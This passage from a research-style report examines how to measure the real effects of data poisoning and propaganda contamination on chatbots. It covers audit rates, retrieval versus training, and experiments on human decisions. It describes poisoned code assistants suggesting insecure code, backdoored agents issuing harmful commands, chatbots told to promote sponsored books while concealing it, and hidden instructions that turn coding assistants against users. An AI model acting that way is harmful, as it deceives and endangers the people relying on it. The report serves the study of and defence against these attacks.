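| Same | Same | Same | Linking to the Pravda network | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | 300 | Citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
| Miller, for Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | Treating the claim as legitimate, repeating it uncritically or endorsing it | 16.6% |
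| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Citing sources that hostile states own or influence | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Nearly 90,000, including those about ordinary news | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

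These figures can't all be estimates of the same thing. Most of the disagreement comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted.

### Leading questions and ordinary ones

Maristany de las Casas measured how the wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. On peace talks, the neutral question asked about the main obstacles to peace, the biased one asked why Ukraine was refusing to end the war, and the "malicious" one asked for details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging the war out for profit. Across all topics, the chatbots cited these sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones. With about 100 answers of each kind, the difference between 11% and 24% is probably not due to chance, but the difference between 18% and either of the other figures could easily be.

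Greene and Shapiro found the same pattern on a larger scale. Fewer than 10% of the models' answers to questions built from propaganda endorsed Kremlin narratives, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* says that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes a result less certain but is about as likely to lower it as to raise it. The small audit by Alyukov and colleagues, for example, found a rate of only 5%. The choice of questions better explains rates that are consistently too high, and the paper's abstract also criticises earlier auditors for not explaining how they wrote their questions.

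Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither the full set of prompts nor the scoring rules for its audit, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the Demos audit, adds that NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to fail.

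NewsGuard's choice of questions may not fully explain its high rate of 33.5%. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report and collected 160 answers to them. Even if all 21 endorsements in their study came from these answers, the rate would be only 13%. The remaining gap could come from the other NewsGuard prompts, the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, changes to the chatbots between the two tests, or stricter scoring. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains the gap without NewsGuard's prompts and scoring rules.

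### How 30% becomes 0.3%

The same system can have a high rate in an audit and a low exposure rate, with no mistake in either figure. Suppose an auditor writes 100 questions about a planted story and the chatbot repeats the story in 30 of its answers. Among people who ask the chatbot about the war, only 10 questions in every 1,000 concern that story, and the other answers never mention it:

| Kind of question | Share of the auditor's questions | Share of users' questions | Answers that repeat the story |
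|---|---|---|---|
| About the planted story | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Anything else about the war | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| **Overall rate** | **30%** | **0.3%** | |

The exposure rate is $0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.003$, or 0.3%. If the chatbot answers a million questions about the war each day, 3,000 of those answers still repeat the story.

The auditor's 30% applies to someone who has seen the story on social media and asks the chatbot whether it is true. The 0.3% applies to a typical question about the war, and it can change quickly even if the chatbot doesn't. If the story goes viral and makes up 20% of questions for a few days, the exposure rate rises to 6%.

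The denominator matters just as much. If questions about the war are 1% of everything people ask the chatbot, the exposure rate across all questions is only 0.003%. A headline that gives a percentage "of answers" should therefore specify which questions it covers.

The low figure depends on the chatbot almost never repeating the story in answer to ordinary questions. If it repeated the story in 0.1% of its other answers about the war, the exposure rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, and a quarter of exposures would come from questions the auditor never asked. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of answers, which is a good reason for audits as large as Greene and Shapiro's. However, their questions are based on news reports, which may not reflect what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which auditors could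 use to weight their results.

### What the auditors counted

GDI's 70% is the highest of the main figures, and much of it comes from counting every repetition of a claim, even those with a warning. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry had claimed so, but that it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation. Many people would consider that a good answer, but it counts as a repetition because it includes the claim.

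The report gives enough detail to recalculate the rates. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Across all 128 answers on contested claims, the rates were about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The two models repeated claims at almost the same rate, but Mistral endorsed them far more often. These rates are still high, but GDI chose the questions because reliable coverage was scarce.

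In the Demos audit, 16.6% of answers could serve the propagandists' interests. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The first two figures are better reported separately, because an answer that discusses Ukraine's electricity shortages without mentioning a Russian front group may contain nothing false.

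The results of audits that count sources depend on which sources are on the list. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries" in most of their answers about international conflicts. "Aligned" is a much wider category than "planted", since a newspaper can agree with a government on some issue without taking orders from it. Counts of the covert Pravda network alone are much lower. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to it in 300 answers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that it accounted for 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources, most of which went to openly Russian state media and institutions. If the share was the same in Russian and each affected answer cited the network once, only about one Russian-language answer in 290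 cited it.

A blocklist of suspicious sites can also miss propaganda that appears elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results that people labelled for Russian propaganda, contains 251 documents that supported a propaganda narrative but came from sites not on a blocklist. Of these, 69% came from mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions harm Europe rather than Russia. It is hard to tell from content alone whether such an article is propaganda or its author's sincere opinion.

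Asking each question only once can also mislead. When GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, the answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Alyukov and colleagues found that pairs of Gemini's answers to the same prompt disagreed 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

### Language and data voids

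In the Latvian election study, answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources more than eight times as often as answers in Latvian. A search in Russian finds pages in Russian, and the Russian state publishes a great many of them. The problem isn't limited to Latvia, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found a rate of 20.9% for Russian-language questions about the 2026 Swedish election. Maristany de las Casas's ISD audit found little difference between languages, with such sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each in French and German. The audit didn't include Russian, so its results don't conflict with the Latvian ones.

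An answer can cite a state source and still be accurate. The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. An answer that gave the correct election date and linked to a Russian state site would count towards the 34.6%.

Another explanation for high rates is the data void, a topic on which few reliable sources exist. If a false story describes an event that never happened, reputable journalists may have written nothing about it, and a search then finds only the pages that spread it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes false corruption stories that mention specific luxury properties, such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Very few honest articles would contain the same combination of names, so a question that includes them retrieves mostly planted pages.

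The results of Alyukov and colleagues fit this explanation:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers that linked to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known false claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The count of zero is weaker evidence than 96 answers would suggest, because those answers came from only three prompts. A fourth prompt about another famous claim could have produced several links.

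The researchers treat data voids as an alternative to "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false stories so that language models pick them up. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links to the network across all kinds of question. But planted pages should succeed first where they have the least competition, so grooming with limited success would also produce the observed pattern. The researchers' better argument is that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, so the network's operators don't seem to be targeting gaps in coverage. This is evidence about the operators' intent, but a user who asks about an obscure claim sees the same answer whatever they intended.

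Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources in their Latvian results appeared most often on well-documented topics, which data voids don't explain. The two studies may differ because they mostly measured different sources. A search engine may show a little-known covert site only when there is little other coverage, while a large state broadcaster can rank well on widely covered subjects.

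### Which product people use

The Demos audit used models that developers can build into their own software, and two of the companies objected that these differ from their consumer products. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired the model tested and had never offered it in ChatGPT. Mistral said that its ready-made assistant has reasoning and context checks that the raw model lacks. These objections make the result a weak estimate of what ChatGPT's users see, though it is still relevant to people who use apps built on such models.

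Search engines may expose more people to planted content than chatbots do. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. People may see these summaries without having chosen to consult an AI system, so studies of chatbots alone could miss a large part of the exposure.

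The ranking of the chatbots also depends on the measure, so someone who reported only one could choose which chatbot looks best. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

### Did the chatbot learn the claim or look it up?

None of these audits shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data, and most of the findings fit retrieval contamination better. Even NewsGuard, whose report did much to popularise the idea of grooming, describes the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. GDI asked about a Russian claim about Volnoye from July 2026, and Mistral was repeating it by August, which left very little time for it to enter through training.

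Similar evidence counts against training as the explanation for NewsGuard's results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the Common Crawl web archive as of November 2024. The chatbots NewsGuard tested a few months later could hardly have learned much from so few articles. They might still have learned the same claims from pages in other languages, from pages collected by the companies' own crawlers, or from the Russian sources that the network copies.

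Miller says that the operation works through retrieval and reports 437 different links to its content in the answers. flyingpenguin objects that the Demos researchers never checked whether the claims came from the models' training data instead. The objection is reasonable, because links alone don't show where a claim came from. flyingpenguin is also right to question some of the evidence that the operators designed their pages for AI systems. It says that one supposed sign, a tag that lets search engines show any amount of a page's text, comes from a standard WordPress plugin and also appears on Demos's own website.

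Four tests could separate the two routes:

| Test | Expected result if the claim comes from retrieval | Expected result if it comes from training |
|---|---|---|
| Turn search off and ask again | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Leave search on, but block the planted pages and all copies | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| With search on, ask an older model trained before the pages appeared | The claim appears | The claim is absent |
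| With search off, compare two models trained with and without the planted text | No difference | Only the model trained on the text repeats the claim |

Both routes can operate at once, so turning search off might make the claim less common without removing it. The tests also need a control for the chatbot's tendency to agree with leading questions. An auditor could invent claims that are similar to the planted ones but have never appeared anywhere, and ask about them in the same leading style. If the chatbot agrees with 10% of the invented claims and 15% of the planted ones, the planted text explains at most about a third of its agreement with the planted claims. Subtracting a clean model's success rate in a poisoning experiment serves the same purpose.

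GDI tried a version of the second test on Claude, with a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Content from those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. That difference is well within chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. The model may already have learned the claims, it may have been agreeing with the question, or other sites may have carried the same stories. Running the same questions with search off would help distinguish these explanations.

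### Evidence that state media can affect training

Text from propaganda sites gets into the sources that developers train on. By November 2025, DFRLab had counted about 40,000 pages of English-language Pravda content in Common Crawl, up from 37 articles a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly 2 billion pages with each monthly release. DFRLab says this content will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but that claim goes well beyond the evidence. Nobody has shown how many of the pages get through developers' filters.

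DFRLab also looked for signs that a finished model had learned such text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original wording. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from Reliable Recent News (which DFRLab calls "Reliable Russian News"), a site in the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

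These tests don't establish whether a model accepts an article's claims. A model may recite the article when given its first sentence but reject its claims when a user asks about them, or it may have learned the claims without the wording. The tested model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the tests can't yet show whether models have learned from the network.

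A site's design can accidentally keep its articles out of Common Crawl's archive. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text.

The best causal evidence about training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave an open model additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state. For comparison, the study instead trained the model on other state-controlled news or on general Chinese web text. The scripted news made the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. It had the largest effect, followed by the other state news and then the general text. Audits of chatbots lack this kind of comparison.

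The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and human raters judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the raters' choices were close to chance, so a general difference between the languages probably doesn't explain the result. This doesn't prove that state media caused the effect, because Chinese and English training text differ in many other ways.

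State newspapers also differ from planted pages. Waight and colleagues found more than 3.1 million documents matching state-coordinated media in the Chinese part of one public training dataset, nearly 80 times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab counted. Much of this material is ordinary news, and its effect on a model may be a by-product of state control of the press.

The kind of text developers train a model on is not a safe guide to the views it expresses. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared the open model Gemma 3 with three versions that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers, asking all four about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. On the Russian questions, a version adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian disinformation least, while the version for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly.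 Finding Pravda pages in a training set is therefore a reason to test the model's answers with search turned off and compare them with those of a model trained without those pages.

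## Influence: do people and institutions decide differently?

A planted claim can appear in thousands of answers without changing what anyone does. The decision effect is the difference that poisoning makes to a decision. If $D$ is a decision such as buying a certain product or approving a loan, then

$$\text{Decision effect} = P(D \mid \text{poisoned system}) - P(D \mid \text{clean system})$$

Both probabilities have to describe similar people facing the same choice. The surest way to achieve this is to assign people to the two systems at random.

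Suppose 100 buyers ask a chatbot which supplier to use. With a clean chatbot, 30 of them choose supplier X. A poisoned version recommends X to 60 of the 100, so its attack success rate is 60%:

| Buyers using the poisoned chatbot | Number | Choose X | Would choose X with the clean chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the recommendation but wanted X anyway | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| See it and ignore it | 20 | 0 | 0 |
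| See it, check it and find a better supplier | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| See it and change their minds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Don't see it | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| **All** | **100** | **40** | **30** |

The decision effect is 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points. The other 50 recommendations did not change anyone's choice, although the 12 buyers who checked lost some time.

The decision effect is also a net figure. If the recommendation had annoyed ten buyers who wanted X, and they had gone elsewhere, the effect would have been zero even though 20 people had changed their decisions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found this kind of reaction when chatbots argued for higher or lower defence spending. Some people moved towards the chatbot's position, but conservatives who heard the case for cuts were more likely to reject it or change the subject.

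### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the closest direct test of whether poisoning changes people's decisions, reported in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They poisoned an open code-writing model so that it suggested insecure code, built it into a popular code editor, and gave it to professional programmers without telling them it was poisoned. Thirty programmers from three companies took part, including 12 who worked in cybersecurity. Ten had a tool that writes code from a description, ten had a tool that suggests how to continue a line, and ten had no assistant.

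Each programmer had three tasks: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up a website's numerical address. The researchers checked the encryption code for two weaknesses and the other programs for one each. These are the shares of programmers whose code had each weakness:

| Weakness | Poisoned code generator | Poisoned code completion | No assistant | Generator minus no assistant (points) |
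|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% | 56 |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% | 69 |
| Database open to injected commands | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| Operating system open to injected commands | 70% | 50% | 20% | 50 |

In the database task, the poison made no measurable difference to how many programmers wrote insecure code. Nine of the ten with the code generator did, all using the poisoned suggestion, but nine of the ten without an assistant made the same mistake. The comparison matters because counting accepted suggestions alone would give the attack a 90% success rate.

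The same thing can happen when the clean model itself makes the mistake. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, dropped two combinations of model and flaw from its tests because the models often wrote the vulnerable code on clean tasks too.

The other differences in the table are large, but the groups were small. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 50 points on the last task about 7% of the time. The encryption task results are much harder to explain by chance.

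More importantly, no group used a clean version of the assistant, so the last column combines the effect of the poison with the effect of having an assistant at all. Programmers without one searched the web, and four found the same page with a secure encryption example. Eight avoided the operating system flaw because they left a setting at its safe default. A clean assistant might also have kept programmers away from such pages, and might have written insecure code of its own. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by the assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable.

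A clean assistant can also make code more secure. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelance programmers a password storage task and let those using an AI assistant choose which one. Those told to use an assistant and to store the passwords securely wrote more secure code than those who used no assistant. The differences in the table may therefore overstate or understate the effect of the poison.

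One programmer who had the code completion tool did change a decision. The programmer first chose a secure encryption method, then accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while fixing an unrelated error. Expertise generally offered little protection, since none of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a secure key.

The experiment ended when the programmers handed in their code. In a company, a colleague or an automated scanner might catch the flaw before release. The participants may also have taken less care than usual because the tasks had nothing to do with their real work.

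A later experiment supports the finding that programmers readily accept bad suggestions. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, studied 76 freelancers, most of whom had an assistant manipulated to suggest an insecure way to store passwords. Of those warned about insecure suggestions, 32% still accepted weak code, often confident that it was secure. A full replication of Oh and colleagues' study would add a group using the same model without the poisoning.

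### Experiments with biased chatbots

Researchers have tested whether biased chatbots change people's political and consumer choices, but they biased the chatbots through written instructions rather than by poisoning training data. A user sees only the answer, so the same words should have the same effect whichever method produced them. The experiments suggest what a poisoned chatbot could achieve if it behaved like the instructed ones, but they don't show that poisoning could make it behave that way. An instructed chatbot can tailor its argument to each user and respond to objections, whereas most poisoning experiments have planted much simpler behaviour.

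Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version.

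Democrats who used the conservative chatbot reduced education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's share by 6.6. Participants who recognised the bias seemed no less affected by it.

These are changes from the first budget to the final one, so they aren't decision effects, because people may also revise a budget after talking to a neutral chatbot. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group, but another, smaller change, the 3.0 points that Democrats added to public safety, did not. In a second task, about little-known political topics, even the neutral chatbot moved both parties towards the liberal position on liberal-backed topics. Without the neutral group, the researchers could have mistaken that movement for an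 effect of the bias.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured influence on decisions more clearly. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% did. Covert promotion therefore raised the share by about 14 percentage points, and only 14.6% of people in that group said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot was told to promote the books but not to hide its intent, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, so concealment made it considerably less persuasive.

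The stakes were very low, however. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and in every group most people took the dollar. People may be harder to steer when they choose a medicine or a business partner, but there is some evidence that steering also works on more important choices. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an earlier experiment found that chatbots with hidden objectives could lead users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

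The most realistic experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

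| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 point (95% range −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. This rarity explains only part of the result. Even among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated shift was just 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

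Even with this restrained approach, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment may overstate how much a chatbot would influence people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot regularly. But a determined company could have more influence than the experiment found if it argued more forcefully or trained a model specifically to persuade.

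Everyone in the book experiment had come to choose a book, so every conversation was about the decision the chatbot was meant to influence. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. A poisoned model that recommends a certain product to people who ask what to buy resembles the first case, while one with a slanted view of a political issue is closer to the second. The same attack success rate could therefore have very different effects on people's decisions.

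Experiments like these were rare until recently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, found that only nine of 86 papers on generative AI and influence operations claimed to measure impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies, and many of their measures, such as whether people could recognise AI-generated content, had little to do with decisions.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong decision

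People can easily mistake a model's output for a decision, as an older medical study illustrates. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) poisoned models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much. The strongest attack changed the predicted doses of half the patients by an average of 139.31%. An increase of that size would turn a predicted dose of 5 mg into almost 12 mg.

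The warfarin result was important at the time because it expressed a model's error in units that matter to doctors. But no patients or clinicians took part in the study. The doses were predictions calculated from existing data, and nobody tested whether a doctor would have prescribed them. Doctors also check patients on warfarin with blood tests and adjust the dose. They might catch an implausibly large change more easily than a modest one, so the largest change in the study isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

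*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) studied the same problem with 2% of the data poisoned, and counted how many fewer patients would receive an acceptable dose. This is a better measure, because a change matters most when it takes a patient outside the safe range. But it still assumes that doctors follow the model without question. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would have to show clinicians realistic cases with advice from either a clean or a poisoned model, and compare their prescriptions.

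In an institution, several people may review a decision before it takes effect. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of wrong outputs. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently would reduce that to 4%. But if both check outputs against the same contaminated source, the second may catch nothing the first missed, leaving the figure at 20%. Hershkovitz warns of analysts and AI systems both relying on a corrupted reference, such as an altered Wikipedia article.

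Hershkovitz also recommends war games to test how decision-makers behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. With a small addition, these games could measure how poisoning affects institutions' decisions. Several teams would face the same scenario, some with a clean system and some with a poisoned one, and the organisers would compare their decisions. Each type of system would need more than one team, because two teams can reach different decisions even with identical information.

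### When software acts without a person deciding

A person who reads a wrong answer can ignore it, but a software agent with permission to act may carry out its own wrong output immediately.

Suppose a poisoned system puts the wrong account number on 20 of 1,000 invoices, and a clean system makes no such errors. If a clerk catches 90% of the errors, two payments go to the wrong account, and the decision effect is 0.2 percentage points. If an agent pays the invoices by itself, all 20 payments go to the wrong account, and the effect is 2 percentage points, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

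For agents, an attack success rate can therefore come close to measuring an effect on decisions, provided that researchers count completed actions and compare them with a clean agent's. Hu and colleagues made such a comparison and found that backdoored agents produced a harmful computer command, while clean ones never did. Even then, the rate applies only to tasks that contain the trigger, and an agent's permissions may prevent the command from doing any damage. A company can also require human approval for risky actions, so that a person makes the decision, like the clerk in the example, as long as that person reads the request.

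*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in outside files and services can lead a coding assistant to take harmful actions on a programmer's computer. These attacks work through what the assistant reads while working, so they aren't evidence about poisoned training data, but they do show that the last step, from a model's output to damage on a real machine, may not require a human mistake.

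### Grading operations by how far they spread

Investigators who expose propaganda campaigns can seldom run experiments on the audience. Many use the Breakout Scale instead, which Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed for comparing influence operations while they are still under way. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform and one community | A burst of 15,000 Polish tweets in 2017 that died out within hours |
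| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar and the World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | An actor sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
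| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which several officials resigned |

Nimmo says the scale approximates potential impact, which may differ from actual impact. In 2016, for instance, Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people on one side to bring guns. The call for weapons puts the operation in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen people joined that side and nobody was hurt.

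AI companies have adopted the scale for their reports on misuse. In 2024, OpenAI described five state-backed or commercial operations that had used its models, none of which got above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI later put a campaign it calls "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes a Chinese operation against the building of US data centres and reports "no evidence of meaningful breakout". In all these cases, the operators used AI to produce or support propaganda rather than poisoning a model.

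The scale suits poisoning less well because it tracks messages as they spread between public communities, while a chatbot answers each user privately. A poisoned chatbot could mislead a million people and still look like a Category One operation, because everything happened on one platform. An attack on a single bank's fraud detector might never become public. Publicity could also cause a harmless attack to be rated too high, since coverage in major newspapers would meet the description of Category Four even if the poison had never misled anyone.

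*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also considers the Breakout Scale too focused on operations that need wide exposure. It proposes a framework that also covers people's individual interactions with AI and the information inherent in models. The scale can still be useful for the public part of an attack, for example if a politician repeats a planted claim from a chatbot. Investigators would then need evidence that the politician got the claim from the chatbot and wouldn't have made it anyway.

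### What documented incidents show

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Hershkovitz treats Tay as an example of how users can rapidly change a model's behaviour by interacting with it. But some of the messages were text that users had told Tay to repeat, so they don't show what it had learned.

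The clearest decision to come out of the incident was Microsoft's decision to withdraw Tay. That was a success for anyone who wanted to embarrass the company, but it would have been a failure for anyone who wanted to change the opinions of Tay's users, because the manipulation was so obvious that it ended almost at once.

Velez and colleagues describe a more recent case of a chatbot misbehaving in public. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. They cite it as an example of the fear that companies could steer users through a chatbot's instructions or training. It isn't evidence that an outsider poisoned the data or that Grok's claims changed anyone's mind.

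Hershkovitz presents four "prominent real-world" cases of data poisoning: Tay, the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network, and the warfarin study. The warfarin study was a laboratory experiment, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the Wikipedia and LAION attacks without harming the public datasets. The audits of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots measured the chatbots' answers and citations. None of the four is a documented case of a person or institution deciding differently because a deployed model had learned from poisoned data.

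That absence is only weak evidence that no such decisions have occurred. If poisoning raised the share of people who made some choice from 50% to 51%, a randomised experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Outside an experiment, there is usually no comparison group using a clean version of the system.

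## Combining the measures: when does a high success rate mean a successful attack?

A poisoning attack with a 95% success rate and negligible collateral damage can still fail in practice, Hershkovitz argues, if it can't evade attribution, persist through updates or influence the target's systems and decisions. Written out with its unstated steps, the argument is:

1. An attack succeeds in practice only if the attackers get what they wanted.
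2. They don't get it if someone identifies them.
3. They don't get it if an update removes the poisoned behaviour.
4. They don't get it if nothing changes in the target's systems or decisions.
5. A 95% success rate with little collateral damage doesn't rule out any of these outcomes.
6. Therefore, an attack with those results can still fail.

There is good evidence that laboratory results don't rule these outcomes out. Clean preference training nearly eliminated some of the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted, and in Oh and colleagues' database task the poison made no measurable difference to how many programmers wrote insecure code. Laboratory tests don't cover attribution.

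The premise about identification is false as a general rule, since the Pravda network went on publishing after VIGINUM exposed it.

An update stops an attack only if it arrives before the attack achieves its goal. If a backdoor helps someone steal a file in the first week after release, the theft has succeeded even if next month's version lacks the backdoor. Some backdoors also survive a great deal of further training, as one of Hu and colleagues' backdoors did.

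A successful attack almost certainly has to change something in the target's systems or decisions, but the change doesn't have to come from someone believing a wrong answer. Hershkovitz warns that commanders will act more slowly if they can't tell whether an AI system's advice reflects reality or manipulation, and describes this loss of confidence as "a transfer of initiative to the adversary". An attacker could get that result by being caught, or even by announcing an attack that never took place. In the second case the success rate would be zero, so a high rate isn't always necessary either.

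One kind of attacker with one kind of failure is enough to show that an attack with a high success rate can fail. It doesn't follow that such attacks usually fail, or that every successful attack has to meet all three of Hershkovitz's conditions.

### A chain of probabilities

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a laboratory figure can leave out:

| Step | Chance, if every earlier step has happened |
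|---|---|
| A developer collects the poisoned data | 30% |
| The data passes the developer's filters | 50% |
| The effect reaches the released model | 60% |
| The released model misbehaves when the trigger appears | 95% |

$$0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.0855 \approx 8.6\%$$

A laboratory study typically reports only the 95%. Raising that figure to 100% would increase the total to only 9%, while doubling the chance of collection would double the total.

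These are conditional probabilities. The 50%, for instance, is the chance that data passes the filters once a developer has collected it. Filling in the chain with published figures from separate studies can give a badly wrong result. For example, Hu and colleagues' final success rates already include any losses during post-training, so multiplying them by another study's estimate of how much survives post-training would count those losses twice.

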